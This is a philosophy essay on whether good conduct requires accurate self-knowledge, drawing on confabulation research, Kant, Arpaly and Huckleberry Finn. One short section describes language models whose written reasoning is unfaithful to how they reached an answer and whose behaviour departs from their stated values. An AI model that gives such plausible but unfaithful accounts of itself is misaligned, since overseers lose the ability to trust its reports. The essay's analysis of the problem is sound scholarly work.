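# Does Good Moral Conduct Require Accurate Self-Knowledge? Human Confabulation and Its Lessons for AI Alignment

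## What counts as self-knowledge, good conduct and confabulation

Self-knowledge is true and well-grounded belief about oneself. Moral traditions have long treated it as part of wisdom, as in the ancient oracle's command to "know yourself". Since the 1970s, psychologists have reported many experiments in which people sincerely give wrong explanations of their own choices. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters for ethics, including whether someone who is wrong about herself can still act well.

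In an example devised by the philosopher Jesse Summers, Nora passes a man who is begging and gives him some money because he frightens her. She does not notice the fear, and when a friend asks why she gave, she says that people ought to help those in need. She believes her answer. Anneli Jefferson (2018) retells the example in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* while weighing the moral costs and benefits of such mistakes. Nora is plainly wrong about something, but it is harder to say what she is wrong about and whether it counts against what she did.

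### Knowing one's reasons, one's values and one's future behaviour

Nora has a false belief about why she acted. She may still be right about what she values. Perhaps she has cared about poverty for years, even though she gave out of fear this time. She may also be right or wrong about how she will behave. Her prediction that she will give to the next person who asks, for example, could fail if that person is frail and unthreatening. Conversely, a man may know why he snapped at a waiter but not that he will do it again tomorrow.

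Philosophers usually use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one is feeling or what one believes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). Most think people gain at least some of this knowledge by introspection, which gives them access to their own minds that outside observers lack. Quassim Cassam complains in *Knowing Yourself* that this literature dwells on trivial examples, like knowing that you believe you are wearing socks. He reserves the term "substantial" self-knowledge for knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities, which takes effort to gain and is easy to get wrong.

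The British politician Tony Benn once asked in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" Cassam argues that Benn could not settle this just by checking which propositions he believed, because having socialist values also means wanting certain things and habitually seeing events in a certain way. Behaviour does not settle such questions either, since someone may treat people of every race impeccably and yet feel solidarity only with his own. On Cassam's account, people infer their values, partly from thoughts, feelings and imaginings that nobody else can observe, and they can misread this evidence. If Nora concludes from her gift that she is a generous person, she is basing a belief about her values on a mistake about her reasons.

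Philosophers disagree about how far ignorance of what caused a choice implies ignorance of one's own attitudes. Krista Lawlor holds that people's reports of their attitudes lack special authority, partly because the reports match later behaviour poorly. Lisa Bortolotti, in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), replies that this standard is too demanding. People can know what they chose, and sincerely stand by it, without knowing what caused the choice. A shopper who says she likes soft stockings and picks a coarser pair next time may just have unsettled tastes. The reply is convincing for stockings but less so for moral values. If someone says she values honesty but lies whenever it suits her, her behaviour counts against her claim, because valuing honesty partly consists in acting honestly.

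### Four senses of good conduct

Asking whether Nora acted well might mean asking whether she did the right thing. Van Zyl (2009), in *Accidental Rightness*, discusses a doctor, Joe, who is dining out when a man at a nearby table starts to choke. Joe has no wish to help, but he wants to enjoy his steak and impress the other diners, so he dislodges the bone. John Stuart Mill would have said that Joe acted rightly, as does someone who saves a drowning person in the hope of payment. W. D. Ross (1930) distinguished a right act, which is the one that ought to be done, from a morally good act, which comes from a good motive.

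Some virtue ethicists disagree. Michael Slote thinks that a prosecutor who convicts a defendant out of malice acts wrongly, even if he is doing his duty and believes the defendant is guilty. Van Zyl thinks the two camps mostly use the word "right" for different things, one for what is obligatory and the other for what is admirable. Ross's usage makes the present question easier to state because it treats motives separately. In his sense, Nora did the right thing if she ought to have given the money, whatever her motive was and whatever she believes it was.

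Whether she deserves credit is a question about moral worth, which Arpaly's *Moral Worth* defines as how much praise or blame an agent deserves for an action. Two people may give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on her accountant's advice. The donors do not deserve equal praise, even though their gifts are equally desirable. Arpaly explains that a person earns praise for a right act when she does it for the reasons that make it right. Immanuel Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty brings in customers, does not meet this test.

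Nora does not meet this standard either, since her own fear is no part of what makes giving right. She lacks credit because she acted from fear, and she would deserve no more praise if she had known she was afraid. So her case cannot show that moral worth depends on self-knowledge. A better test is someone who acts for the right reasons without realising it, as Arpaly thinks Huckleberry Finn does when he refuses to betray an escaped slave.

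The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as an entrenched disposition to notice, feel, choose and react in characteristic ways, which includes wholeheartedly accepting certain considerations as reasons. A trader who deals honestly only for fear of being caught is therefore not an honest person. According to the entry, it is reckless to attribute a virtue to someone on the basis of one action, or even a series of similar ones, without knowing the reasons behind them. Full virtue also requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a situation calls for and deliberate well about it. Kind children often lack this ability and hurt people they are trying to help.

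Finally, "good conduct" may mean conduct that improves over time. How well a person acts now doesn't show whether she is improving or getting worse. Nora's gift has no moral worth and doesn't show that she is virtuous, but what she tells herself about it could affect what she does next week. Jefferson is mainly interested in this long-run effect.

Anyone who says that good conduct requires self-knowledge could therefore mean any of a dozen things.

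| | Knowing why one acted | Knowing what one values | Knowing how one will behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right action** | Nobody does what she ought to do unless she knows her reasons for doing it. | Nobody does what she ought to do unless she knows what she cares about. | Nobody does what she ought to do unless she can foresee her own behaviour. |
| **Moral worth** | An act earns praise only if the agent knows which reasons moved her. | An act earns praise only if the agent knows that she values what it serves. | An act earns praise only if the agent could have predicted it. |
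| **Stable virtue** | A generous person knows that she gives because others are in need. | A generous person knows that other people's needs matter to her. | A generous person knows when she will give and when she will hold back. |
| **Moral improvement** | People get better only by finding out why they acted badly. | People get better only if they know which values they hold and which they lack. | People get better only if they can foresee where they will slip. |

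Some of these claims are hard to believe as stated. If Nora owed the man help, her gift is a counterexample to the claim that right action always requires knowing one's reasons. Deserving praise also doesn't seem to require predicting one's own conduct. A timid man who astonishes himself by running into a burning house to save a neighbour deserves full credit. The claims about virtue are more plausible. If a virtue involves wholeheartedly accepting certain considerations as reasons over many years, it would be odd for someone who has it to have no idea that she accepts them.

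The answer also depends on what "requires" means. It may mean that self-knowledge is logically necessary, so that an act done without it could not count as good in the relevant sense. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim, which is why philosophers argue about it with invented cases and characters from novels. Or it may mean that self-knowledge is a practical aid. A person's knowledge that she tends to lie when embarrassed is not part of what makes her honest, but it might help her become honest, because she can prepare for embarrassing moments. One counterexample does little to undermine this second claim. Only evidence about actual people can show whether those who know themselves better behave better, and by how much.

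### Confabulation, lying, self-deception and rationalisation

Nora's answer to her friend is a confabulation, a sincere explanation of one's own attitude or act that is poorly grounded in evidence and usually false. The word comes from the Latin *fabula*, meaning "story", and its clinical use refers to a symptom of memory disorders. Bortolotti gives the example of Henry, modelled on a real patient, whose memory is impaired after damage to the front of the brain. When asked how long he has been married, Henry says four months, though it has been about thirty years. When asked how he can then have four children, he says that he and his wife adopted them, which is also false but consistent with his first answer. Henry has lost the memories he would need to answer correctly and, without trying to fool anybody, fills the gap with something that fits what he still knows.

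People without brain damage also confabulate. Bortolotti describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya and explains that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact the two were equal on both counts, and a bias the director was unaware of tipped the decision. Bortolotti counts this as confabulation because the director does not know some of the main causes of her choice and makes a causal claim about it that her evidence does not support. People who confabulate often, though not always, form a further false belief, as the director does when she comes to believe that Arya lacks confidence. Unlike Henry, who has lost information about his past, the director never had the missing information, because introspection does not reveal biases of this sort. It also seems not to reveal smaller influences, such as the position of a product on a table, which apparently swayed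 shoppers in a famous experiment with identical stockings.

The definition of confabulation requires poor grounds rather than falsehood, because a confabulator may be right by luck. A true explanation can also be a bad one. In Summers (2016), *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, a guest leaves a party abruptly and says that he is going to see a friend. This is true, but the friend is his drug dealer and the guest is an addict.

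Two other kinds of answer can be mistaken for confabulation. Suppose fear played no part, and Nora gave because she thought the man was hungry, though he had just eaten. Her explanation of why she gave would then be accurate, even though she was wrong about the man. Or suppose she heard her friend's "why?" as a request to defend the gift. "People ought to help those in need" would then be a justification, possibly a good one, and not a claim about what moved her. Bortolotti draws the same distinctions for shoppers. They complicate many of the experiments, because a subject's answer to "why did you choose that?" does not show whether the subject was explaining the choice or defending it.

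Lying is the easiest to set apart. A liar says what she believes to be untrue, and a confabulator believes what she says.

Self-deception is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), at a minimum a person acquires and keeps a false belief despite evidence against it because of some motive or emotion, and she may behave as if she half knows the truth. An older model treated this as lying to oneself, which seems to require believing and disbelieving the same thing at once. Alfred Mele's influential alternative drops that requirement. Roughly, he counts a person as self-deceived if her desires bias how she treats the evidence, this bias produces the false belief, the evidence she has favours the opposite, and she consciously recognises a significant chance that she is wrong but mistakes her biased thinking for careful reasoning. Van Leeuwen's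 *Self-Deception* (2013) describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm is failing, insists that things are picking up and takes out a loan. Her bias keeps her from using information she has, whereas a typical confabulator lacks the information. The two can overlap. If the director goes to a workshop on hiring bias and still refuses to consider that it might apply to her, Bortolotti would say that she is still confabulating, but she now looks self-deceived too.

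Rationalisation means finding reasons that justify an act or judgement after the fact, whether or not they moved the person. Jefferson distinguishes it from confabulation by its aim, which is to justify oneself rather than to explain oneself. One of Jefferson's examples is walking past a beggar in icy rain, giving nothing, and then watching a friend stop to give. "He would only have spent it on drugs" is a rationalisation. A very detached person might add that she kept walking because it was cold and her wallet was hard to reach, and that the drugs just happen to make this the right decision. She would be justifying herself without confabulating. More often people offer the justification as their actual motive, as Nora does, and so rationalise and confabulate at once. People can also confabulate without justifying themselves. Someone who refuses a friend a loan may gloomily blame her own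 envy when the real cause was worry about money.

Authors use the term "rationalisation" differently. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* uses it for a difference between the justification a person offers for an act or attitude and what really explains it. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes people who act first, then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopt them. If Cushman is right that people adopt these beliefs and desires, a false account of one's reasons can later become partly true.

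### Language models and the three positions

The same questions now arise for language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own and that increasingly carry out tasks for people. Some developers write down the values they want a model to have in a constitution or model specification, then train the model to state and apply them. Some training methods also have the model explain or reflect on its values before it acts. These methods rely on a link between what a model writes about its values and what it does. But the written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer, and researchers then call it unfaithful. The model's behaviour may also depart from the values it states, which is a value-action gap. The term "confabulation" applies to models only in part, since it implies sincerity and nobody has shown that a model can be sincere. But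 a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Some philosophers hold that people cannot act well, at least in the senses that involve moral worth or virtue, unless they know their own reasons or values. Others hold that it is enough for the right considerations to move a person, whether or not she recognises or could report them. A few go further and argue that false self-explanations can make people behave better, because someone who credits herself with a good motive then feels some pressure to live up to it.

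## The view that good conduct requires self-knowledge

Few philosophers think people need self-knowledge to do the right thing on a given occasion. Those who tie good conduct to self-knowledge usually have in mind a person's character or how people become better. Their arguments start from different premises, and someone can accept one while rejecting another.

### Practical wisdom

In *Self-knowledge and moral virtue*, Kathleen Poorman Dougherty (2000) gives an Aristotelian argument that full virtue requires self-knowledge, because full virtue requires practical wisdom and practical wisdom requires self-knowledge.

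The first premise is standard among Aristotelians, so the argument depends on the second. One reason to accept it is that the right action often depends on who is acting. If a sports club asks a recovering gambler to look after its cash box, she would probably be wise to refuse, but she can see this only if she knows what she is likely to do with the money. Aristotle advised people to correct their characters by pulling against their own leanings, as one straightens a bent stick. Emer O'Hagan remarks in *Self-Knowledge and the Development of Virtue* (2017) that this advice seems to assume that people can already describe themselves accurately. Snow (2023) counts self-knowledge and self-appraisal among the capacities that turn ordinary virtue into the full, reasoned kind.

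The self-knowledge in these examples is mostly about one's traits and likely behaviour. The gambler has to know that she can't be trusted with cash, but not why she was tempted to say yes.

Poorman Dougherty does not think self-knowledge is enough for virtue. A woman may understand her character perfectly but be too weak to do what she should, or know that she is a con artist and be proud of it. If so, many self-aware people will behave badly, so a weak link between self-knowledge and good behaviour would not refute the argument. Refuting it would take a fully virtuous person who lacks self-knowledge.

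Mejia-Rivas (2016), in *Ethical Development and the Varieties of Self-Knowledge*, defends the importance of self-knowledge but reports critics' complaint that this picture of virtue is too intellectual and leaves out good people who know themselves poorly. A grandmother might see at once which child needs a scolding and which needs company, yet give a silly explanation about star signs when asked how she can tell. An Aristotelian could reply that she must at least know when she is too tired or cross to trust her own judgement, or she would get it wrong more often. That seems right, but it shows only that practical wisdom requires enough self-knowledge to work around one's weaknesses. She could have that much and still explain her judgements badly. Julia Driver goes further and argues that some virtues, such as modesty, require a degree of ignorance about oneself.

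The argument therefore applies only to fully developed, stable virtue, which few people ever reach, and has little bearing on ordinary decent people.

### Kant's command to know oneself

In the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant calls self-knowledge the first command of all duties to oneself. He means moral self-knowledge, not knowledge of one's talents. A person must find out whether her heart is good or evil and whether her actions come from a pure source, which roughly means that she puts duty ahead of self-love when the two conflict. Kant calls this inquiry a descent into "the hell of self-cognition" and thinks there is no other way to become better.

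Kant also thinks that nobody can complete the task of knowing themselves. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that we cannot establish with certainty even one case in which somebody acted purely from duty. A woman may search her mind, find no motive except duty strong enough to explain a great sacrifice, and still have acted from a hidden impulse of self-love. Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, calls this the Opacity Thesis and finds two grounds for it in Kant: introspection cannot reach a person's underlying disposition, and people like to flatter themselves.

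Watching one's own behaviour does not solve the problem. Messina (2013), in *Kant and the Priority of Self-Knowledge*, describes someone who offers to mind a colleague's children for a weekend so she can meet a deadline. He would rather not, but he judges that he ought to help. If she meets the deadline, though, she will probably win a promotion and send him projects with generous expense accounts. His offer fits both "help others where I can" and "help others when it pays in the long run", and he would naturally prefer to think he acted on the first principle.

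Kant holds that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do, so it is puzzling how they could have a duty to know their own hearts. Jeanine Grenberg answers that the duty is only to keep trying. Ware appeals to conscience. A person can be wrong about whether her motives were pure but, in Kant's view, not about whether she has honestly examined them. On Ware's reading, the duty is therefore to be honest with oneself, which is easier to fulfil than a duty to be right. However, a sincere confabulator could fulfil it completely and still be mistaken about why she acted.

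In *Kant on moral self opacity*, Anastasia Berg denies that Kant must hold the Opacity Thesis. On her reading, acting from duty means acting with the consciousness that the moral law is determining one's will, so one cannot do it unknowingly. Aaron Halper objects in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* that having a principle in mind while acting is different from knowing that the principle moved one to act. Confabulation supports Halper's objection. Nora gave to a beggar out of fear, but she may well have been thinking about the duty to help the needy as she did so.

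Halper's own solution is that Kant rules out only knowledge of one's moral successes. People can still discover that they have been stingy or cruel, and Kant commands them to look for such failings. On this reading, people should be most suspicious of their finest moments. The solution fits Kant's wording well, but it is less reassuring as psychology, because people can also deceive themselves about their failings, as Halper concedes. An employer with an unnoticed bias, for example, has no special access to it.

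Messina looks instead to what Ware calls generic self-knowledge, the knowledge that one is, like all human beings, under moral obligations and inclined to evade them. MacKenzie (2025), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Self-Knowledge*, uses the same idea to explain why self-scrutiny can be worthwhile even when it fails. A lecturer notices that she gave her top five marks to white men and wonders whether she is biased. She may never find out, but by asking she treats herself as someone who cares about fairness and might fall short of it. Ware doubts that anyone needs a duty to learn about human corruption, since people soon learn about it from ordinary experience. Someone can also have this knowledge and still be wrong about every particular motive. Nora could know that people are prone to flatter themselves and still tell her friend that she gave out of principle.

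Kant's position is also awkward for anyone who thinks that an act earns moral praise only if the agent knows her reasons for it. Together, that claim and the Opacity Thesis imply that nobody has ever done anything praiseworthy. Kant does not draw this conclusion. He thinks that people may sometimes act purely from duty but cannot be certain when they do. So his command bears on moral improvement rather than on the moral worth of single acts. Even with regard to improvement, Messina asks why someone shouldn't forget about her disposition and just do her duty. As Onora O'Neill points out, a person can try to act on the right principles without knowing how pure her heart is. A defender of Kant's command needs to explain how knowing about a fault helps to correct it.

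### Finding and fixing a fault

In *Self-Knowledge and Moral Stupidity*, O'Hagan (2012) attributes most everyday wrongdoing to crude self-absorption, or "moral stupidity", a phrase from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. For example, a man takes the bigger piece of pie and tells himself that he is helping his companion stick to her diet. He means no harm, but he has noticed that he might be acting greedily and has redescribed the act to remove his discomfort. In O'Hagan's view, thinking about duty can make this worse, because it gives him a reason to want a flattering description.

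Kant pictures self-knowledge as a judge's verdict on oneself, while O'Hagan prefers to compare it to a craft. A musician improves by listening to her playing and by noticing how well she is listening. Merely noticing "I am acting from spite" does not make anyone less spiteful, but someone who keeps paying attention can learn what brings the spite on. O'Hagan borrows this model from Buddhism. In one discourse, the Buddha tells his son Rahula to ask before, during and after every action whether it causes suffering.

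In one of O'Hagan's examples, a woman has thoughtlessly broken a promise to a colleague who has some power over her. She owes him an apology, and it would also be prudent to make one. She walks to his office meaning to apologise out of respect, but he barely looks up. Now she feels slighted, and smoothing things over seems like all he deserves. She can't will herself to act from the better motive. But if she has learned that feeling slighted makes her forget what she owes people, she has a chance to notice it happening and remember why she came.

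By the same reasoning, O'Hagan argues that Kant's grocer cannot become virtuously honest until he realises why he gives correct change. More generally, someone who wants to correct a fault has to know what it is. If she misreads her motives, she will miss the fault or try to correct something else. This is the correction argument, and it is probably the best reason to think that confabulation does moral harm.

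Suppose a manager gives the best assignments to a friend because she likes him, but believes she chooses him because he is the most reliable person on the team. When another employee complains, she takes the complaint seriously and tries to reward reliability more strictly by recording how quickly people answer her messages. Her friend answers fastest because he enjoys hearing from her. He now gets even more of the good work, and her records seem to show that he deserves it.

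This manager wants to be fair and is willing to change, but she is wrong about why she made her choices, so she adopts a remedy that makes the favouritism worse.

But she could stop favouring him without learning the truth. Her employer could rotate the assignments, which would protect her staff, although she would still favour her friends wherever the rota didn't apply. Or she might read that managers tend to overrate people they like, assume she does too, and ask two colleagues to score everyone's work with the names removed. O'Hagan allows for this kind of case. Someone who reads that people eat more sweets when the bowl is see-through can sit further away, and in doing so she acknowledges "a tendency of which I may never be conscious".

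This is a large concession. The manager who applies the research to herself has some self-knowledge, since she has a well-grounded belief about how she is likely to behave. But she got that belief from evidence an outsider would use, and she still can't say why she chose her friend last Tuesday. The Princeton Good Samaritan study, which O'Hagan cites, could teach people something about themselves in the same way. On their way to give a talk, participants passed a stranger who seemed to be ill. Of those in no hurry, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. A reader who concludes that they would probably walk past too if they were late can leave home earlier to avoid being rushed.

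The experiments O'Hagan cites give mixed support on this point. In one, people who adopted the plan "Whenever I see Ina, I will ignore her gender" showed less automatic stereotyping than people told only to judge her fairly, but nothing suggests they needed insight into their own past judgements to use the plan. In another, by Moskowitz and Li, people recalled an occasion when they had failed to live up to their egalitarian values, and this seemed to keep them from racial stereotyping. This result supports the correction argument more directly, because remembering a failure as a failure is a form of self-knowledge. However, both experiments measured quick responses in a laboratory, not lasting changes in character. O'Hagan also mentions a study in which people who had taken an eight-week meditation course were five times as likely as untrained people to act to relieve someone's pain, and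 accepts that people may improve without examining their reasons.

Messina raises a different problem for an earlier version of O'Hagan's account, which assumes that people can recognise their bad inclinations in the situations where they have most reason to hide them. The manager would have to notice her fondness for her friend just when calling it "reliability" is most convenient. O'Hagan would presumably answer that this takes practice, as a craft does. That is reasonable, but a musician can hear a wrong note, whereas someone who misreads her own motives may get no such signal, and years of practice could make her better at explaining them wrongly.

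It may also matter how people learn about their faults. Suppose the personnel department shows the manager figures proving that she favours her friend, and she believes it only because of the figures. The philosopher Richard Moran would say that she is still alienated from her own attitude, like a patient who believes that she resents her sister only because her therapist has good evidence for it. Mejia-Rivas likewise argues that developing virtue requires knowing oneself from the first-person point of view. O'Hagan thinks Moran puts too much weight on this, since noticing a feeling, even without endorsing it, can change what a person does. The figures are enough for the manager to share out assignments fairly, but to become someone whose friendships don't distort her judgement, she probably has to learn to feel their influence as she chooses.

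The correction argument therefore supports the claim that self-knowledge is a practical aid to moral improvement, not a logical requirement. How much it helps depends partly on how well people can predict their own behaviour. The argument also assumes that a false explanation leaves a fault unchanged. *The knowhow of virtue* disputes this, arguing that confabulated reasons can sometimes help virtue develop.

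### An obligation to know one's reasons

Sophie Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, starts from what rationality requires. If someone asks why you think Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, "A reliable website says so" is a good answer. "No reason" is a bad one, and so is an account of how your visual system processed marks on a screen. Keeling concludes that people have an obligation to explain their attitudes by giving the reasons for which they hold them, and to know that these are the reasons. The obligation has exceptions, such as a craving for a Bakewell tart, which nobody has to justify.

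Keeling's evidence comes from confabulation. The shoppers in the stockings experiment cited the knit or the sheerness, when they could have said they had no reason. In other studies, people made up reasons even when researchers had promised that nobody would read them, so fear of embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation. People also seem quicker to credit themselves with reasons than to credit others, although Keeling admits no study has tested this directly. This would all make sense if people believe they ought to know their reasons and want to have met that standard. The wish then distorts how they treat the evidence, roughly as in Mele's account of self-deception. The shopper overlooks that the stockings look the same and that she can't remember comparing them. If people generally believe they have this obligation, Keeling takes that as some evidence that they do.

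Keeling warns against confusing this with a moral obligation. A shopper who invents a reason for liking some stockings has wronged nobody, so the argument doesn't directly show that good conduct, in any of the four senses, requires self-knowledge. The argument matters more when an attitude affects other people. The employee whom the manager passed over can fairly ask why, and if the manager sincerely but wrongly cites her reliability, the employee will waste time disputing it. That gives the manager a moral reason to know her own mind, but it depends on a further premise about what she owes her staff.

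The step from a common belief to a real obligation is the weakest part of Keeling's case. People also commonly believe that they know why they act, and the confabulation studies suggest that they are often wrong. Moreover, if Keeling is right about the cause of confabulation, people give false explanations because they want to meet the obligation. Someone who felt free to say "I have no idea why I picked those" would have a more accurate view of herself.

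### Awareness of what one is doing

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are morally responsible for an act, and so open to praise or blame, only if they are aware of at least some of the facts that give it its moral significance. One of his cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to his parents-in-law's home and attacked them, killing his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him. Parks could steer a car, so his brain was processing plenty of information, but he was not aware of what he was doing to these people. According to Levy, consciousness makes information available throughout the mind, so a person can check what she is about to do against everything else she cares about. Without that check, her act does not express her values and is not a fair basis for judging her.

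This requires awareness of the act more than of oneself. Nora's gift is good because she is giving money to a man in need. She knows that she is doing this, so she passes Levy's test even though she is wrong about her motive. Huckleberry Finn also passes, because he knows that he is protecting Jim, but Zoë Johnson King would object that someone who doesn't know his act is right does right only by accident.

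Awareness of the act does require self-knowledge when the motive is part of what makes the act wrong. The company director who hired Tim over Arya knew that she was filling a post, but not that she was discriminating. On Levy's view, she is not directly to blame for discriminating, although she might be to blame for ignoring earlier warnings about her hiring. His view is therefore odd support for the claim that good conduct requires self-knowledge, since he thinks the director's ignorance of herself excuses her conduct rather than making it worse.

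Many people would not accept the excuse, and we often blame others for wrongs they weren't aware of committing. In Angela Smith's example, someone forgets a close friend's birthday. She isn't aware of slighting anyone, since the date never crosses her mind, yet the friend may reasonably be hurt, because people tend to remember what matters to them. Levy has to say that the friend's resentment is misplaced or that it concerns some earlier carelessness. If the friend is right to resent the forgetting itself, then people can deserve blame for attitudes they don't know they have, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't deserve praise for them too.

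## The view that people can act well without knowing why

If people can deserve praise for attitudes they don't know they have, someone might deserve praise for an act she believes is wrong. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, in chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel. Huck is a white boy of thirteen or fourteen from Missouri, a slave state. He has run away from his violent father and is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson.

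As they get near free territory, Jim says that he will save up to buy his wife and children, or get an abolitionist to steal the children if he can't buy them. Huck is horrified. He thinks that Miss Watson never did him any harm and that he is helping to rob her. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". As he sets off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says "He's white" and keeps them away with a lie about his father having smallpox. He goes back to the raft feeling that he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

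### Sympathy or recognition

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats the episode as a struggle between sympathy and a bad morality. He uses "morality" for the principles that someone sincerely accepts and "sympathy" for any kind of fellow-feeling. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim, and that only a feeling opposes it. Miss Watson has done nothing to deserve losing Jim, and the stranger who owns Jim's children has done nothing to deserve losing them. Jim's parting words "take the tuck all out of" Huck without giving him a new argument.

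Bennett thinks sympathy should sometimes be overridden. A mother who pities her screaming child so much that she won't let the doctor near him may be acting wrongly. He also thinks people sometimes override sympathy when they should follow it. His example is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, whom he describes as pitying his victims, overriding the pity, and getting stomach cramps as a result. Holton argues in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that Bennett is wrong about Himmler. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler also told his generals to be decent to people of their own blood and to nobody else. He was also already discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928. The error matters because Bennett's view depends on sympathy and moral judgement being separate forces, and Himmler was his real-life evidence that they are.

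If a mere feeling stopped Huck, it is also unclear why he deserves any credit. James Montmarquet thinks he doesn't, because Huck doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) replies that requiring this belief doesn't fit many of our everyday moral responses to other people.

Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise for a reflex, like the soft spot people have for animals with big eyes. But she thinks he can't hand Jim over largely because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever reflecting on it. On the raft, Huck has found that Jim talks as he does, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He has even apologised to Jim, which was unthinkable for a white boy in his society. Arpaly contrasts Huck with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race appears, since his opinions are racist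 but his reactions are more egalitarian.

Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement of what is best "akrasia". Arpaly calls Huck's conduct inverse akrasia because he does the right thing against his own judgement. Inverse akrasia need not be admirable. For example, if people ought to brush their teeth every night, a man who decides not to bother and then brushes them anyway also shows inverse akrasia. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because of the reasons that moved him.

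### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Under the first part of Arpaly's principle of praiseworthiness, which Nora failed to meet, a person deserves praise only if she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly calls this being responsive to moral reasons, and a person can do it without recognising the reasons as moral. Under the second part, a person deserves more praise the deeper the moral concern behind her act.

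Many Kantians would say that to deserve praise, a person must also act because the act is right. Arpaly answers with the case of Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He wants to kill Tamara, but he spares her because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Sparing her is right, but not because she is Jewish, and he would have had no scruples about killing her if she weren't. So doing right out of a desire to do right is not enough to earn praise, and if Arpaly is right about Huck, that desire isn't necessary either.

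She uses Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, to explain the second part. His diaries record attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he blamed on tiredness and overcame fairly easily. Suppose that one evening he gives in and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Like Huck, he acts against his own judgement and for a good reason, but he deserves hardly any praise, because a concern he acts on only when exhausted must be shallow. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to make him act against everything he has learnt about slaves. Depth of concern differs from intensity of feeling. A thirsty woman may feel her wish for a drink more keenly than her love for her friends and still care more about her friends.

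Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, asks how many of the features that make an act right a person must respond to in order to deserve praise. Olivia deserves some praise for giving Annabelle a spare cookie because it will make Annabelle happy. Trudy does the same for the same reason, but she is obsessed with Annabelle and would hurt other people to please her. If responding to one central feature is enough, Trudy deserves praise too, which Harman thinks is plainly wrong. If a person must respond to every feature, including that the gift leaves nobody worse off and breaks no promise, nobody ever deserves praise.

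Harman thinks the best repair is to require that the person also respond to the absence of reasons against the act. That separates Olivia from Trudy, but it doesn't explain why Huck deserves praise. The law gave Huck some reason to turn Jim in, and he probably didn't respond to the fact that Jim's freedom outweighed it. So the principle needs a better account of what it takes to respond to moral reasons. Requiring self-knowledge would not supply one, because Trudy would deserve no more praise if she understood her obsession perfectly.

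Huck doesn't know that protecting Jim is right. He also doesn't know why he did it, since he puts it down to weakness. Only this second kind of ignorance is a lack of self-knowledge, and someone can have it without the first. Suppose a nurse stays for an hour after her shift with a frightened patient, then sincerely tells her husband that she was waiting for the traffic to clear. She would have stayed if the roads had been empty, and gone home if the patient had been calm. On Arpaly's principle she deserves praise, because the patient's fear both moved her to stay and made staying good.

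### Whether Huck did right by accident

Zoë Johnson King objects in *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020) that if Huck is as Arpaly describes him, his good deed was an accident. As Holton reports it, her argument depends on the principle that someone who has no idea she is performing an act of a certain type performs an act of that type accidentally. For example, a dinner guest who praises the soup without knowing that her host's son made it compliments the son by accident. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, so he does it accidentally, and accidental acts have no moral worth.

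This is awkward for Arpaly, who says much the same about other people. She denies credit to Kant's grocer and to Ron because they do the right thing only by accident.

Holton thinks Johnson King's principle is too strong, and he offers riding a bicycle as a counterexample. Most cyclists think they steer by turning the handlebars in the direction they want to go. If they did only that, they would skid. To turn right, a cyclist has to lean to the right, and she normally gets the bicycle to lean by briefly turning the handlebars to the left. This is called countersteering, and children learn to do it without realising. Experienced cyclists who get on a tricycle often go the wrong way at first because they are still countersteering. Cyclists countersteer reliably whenever they need to, without knowing that they do, so it is hardly an accident.

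Johnson King might answer that countersteering is part of turning right, and that the cyclist at least knows she is turning right. But Huck knows that he is protecting Jim. If he does it because Jim is a person, and this is what makes it right, then he doesn't do the right thing by accident. The objection also doesn't apply to the nurse. She knows that she is comforting a frightened patient and that this is good, and she is wrong only about why she is doing it. Even if Johnson King is right about Huck, it wouldn't follow that people must know their own reasons to deserve praise.

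### Whether real people are like Huck

Holton himself doesn't think Huck resembles a cyclist, because countersteering happens too fast for the cyclist to notice, whereas Huck agonises over what to do. Some small encouragements people give each other without noticing may be more like countersteering. Holton uses the term "moral blindsight" for acting for a moral reason while completely unaware of doing so. The term comes from a condition in which people can respond to objects they seem to have no awareness of seeing. He accepts that moral blindsight is possible but thinks it must be rare, and that Twain's Huck doesn't have it.

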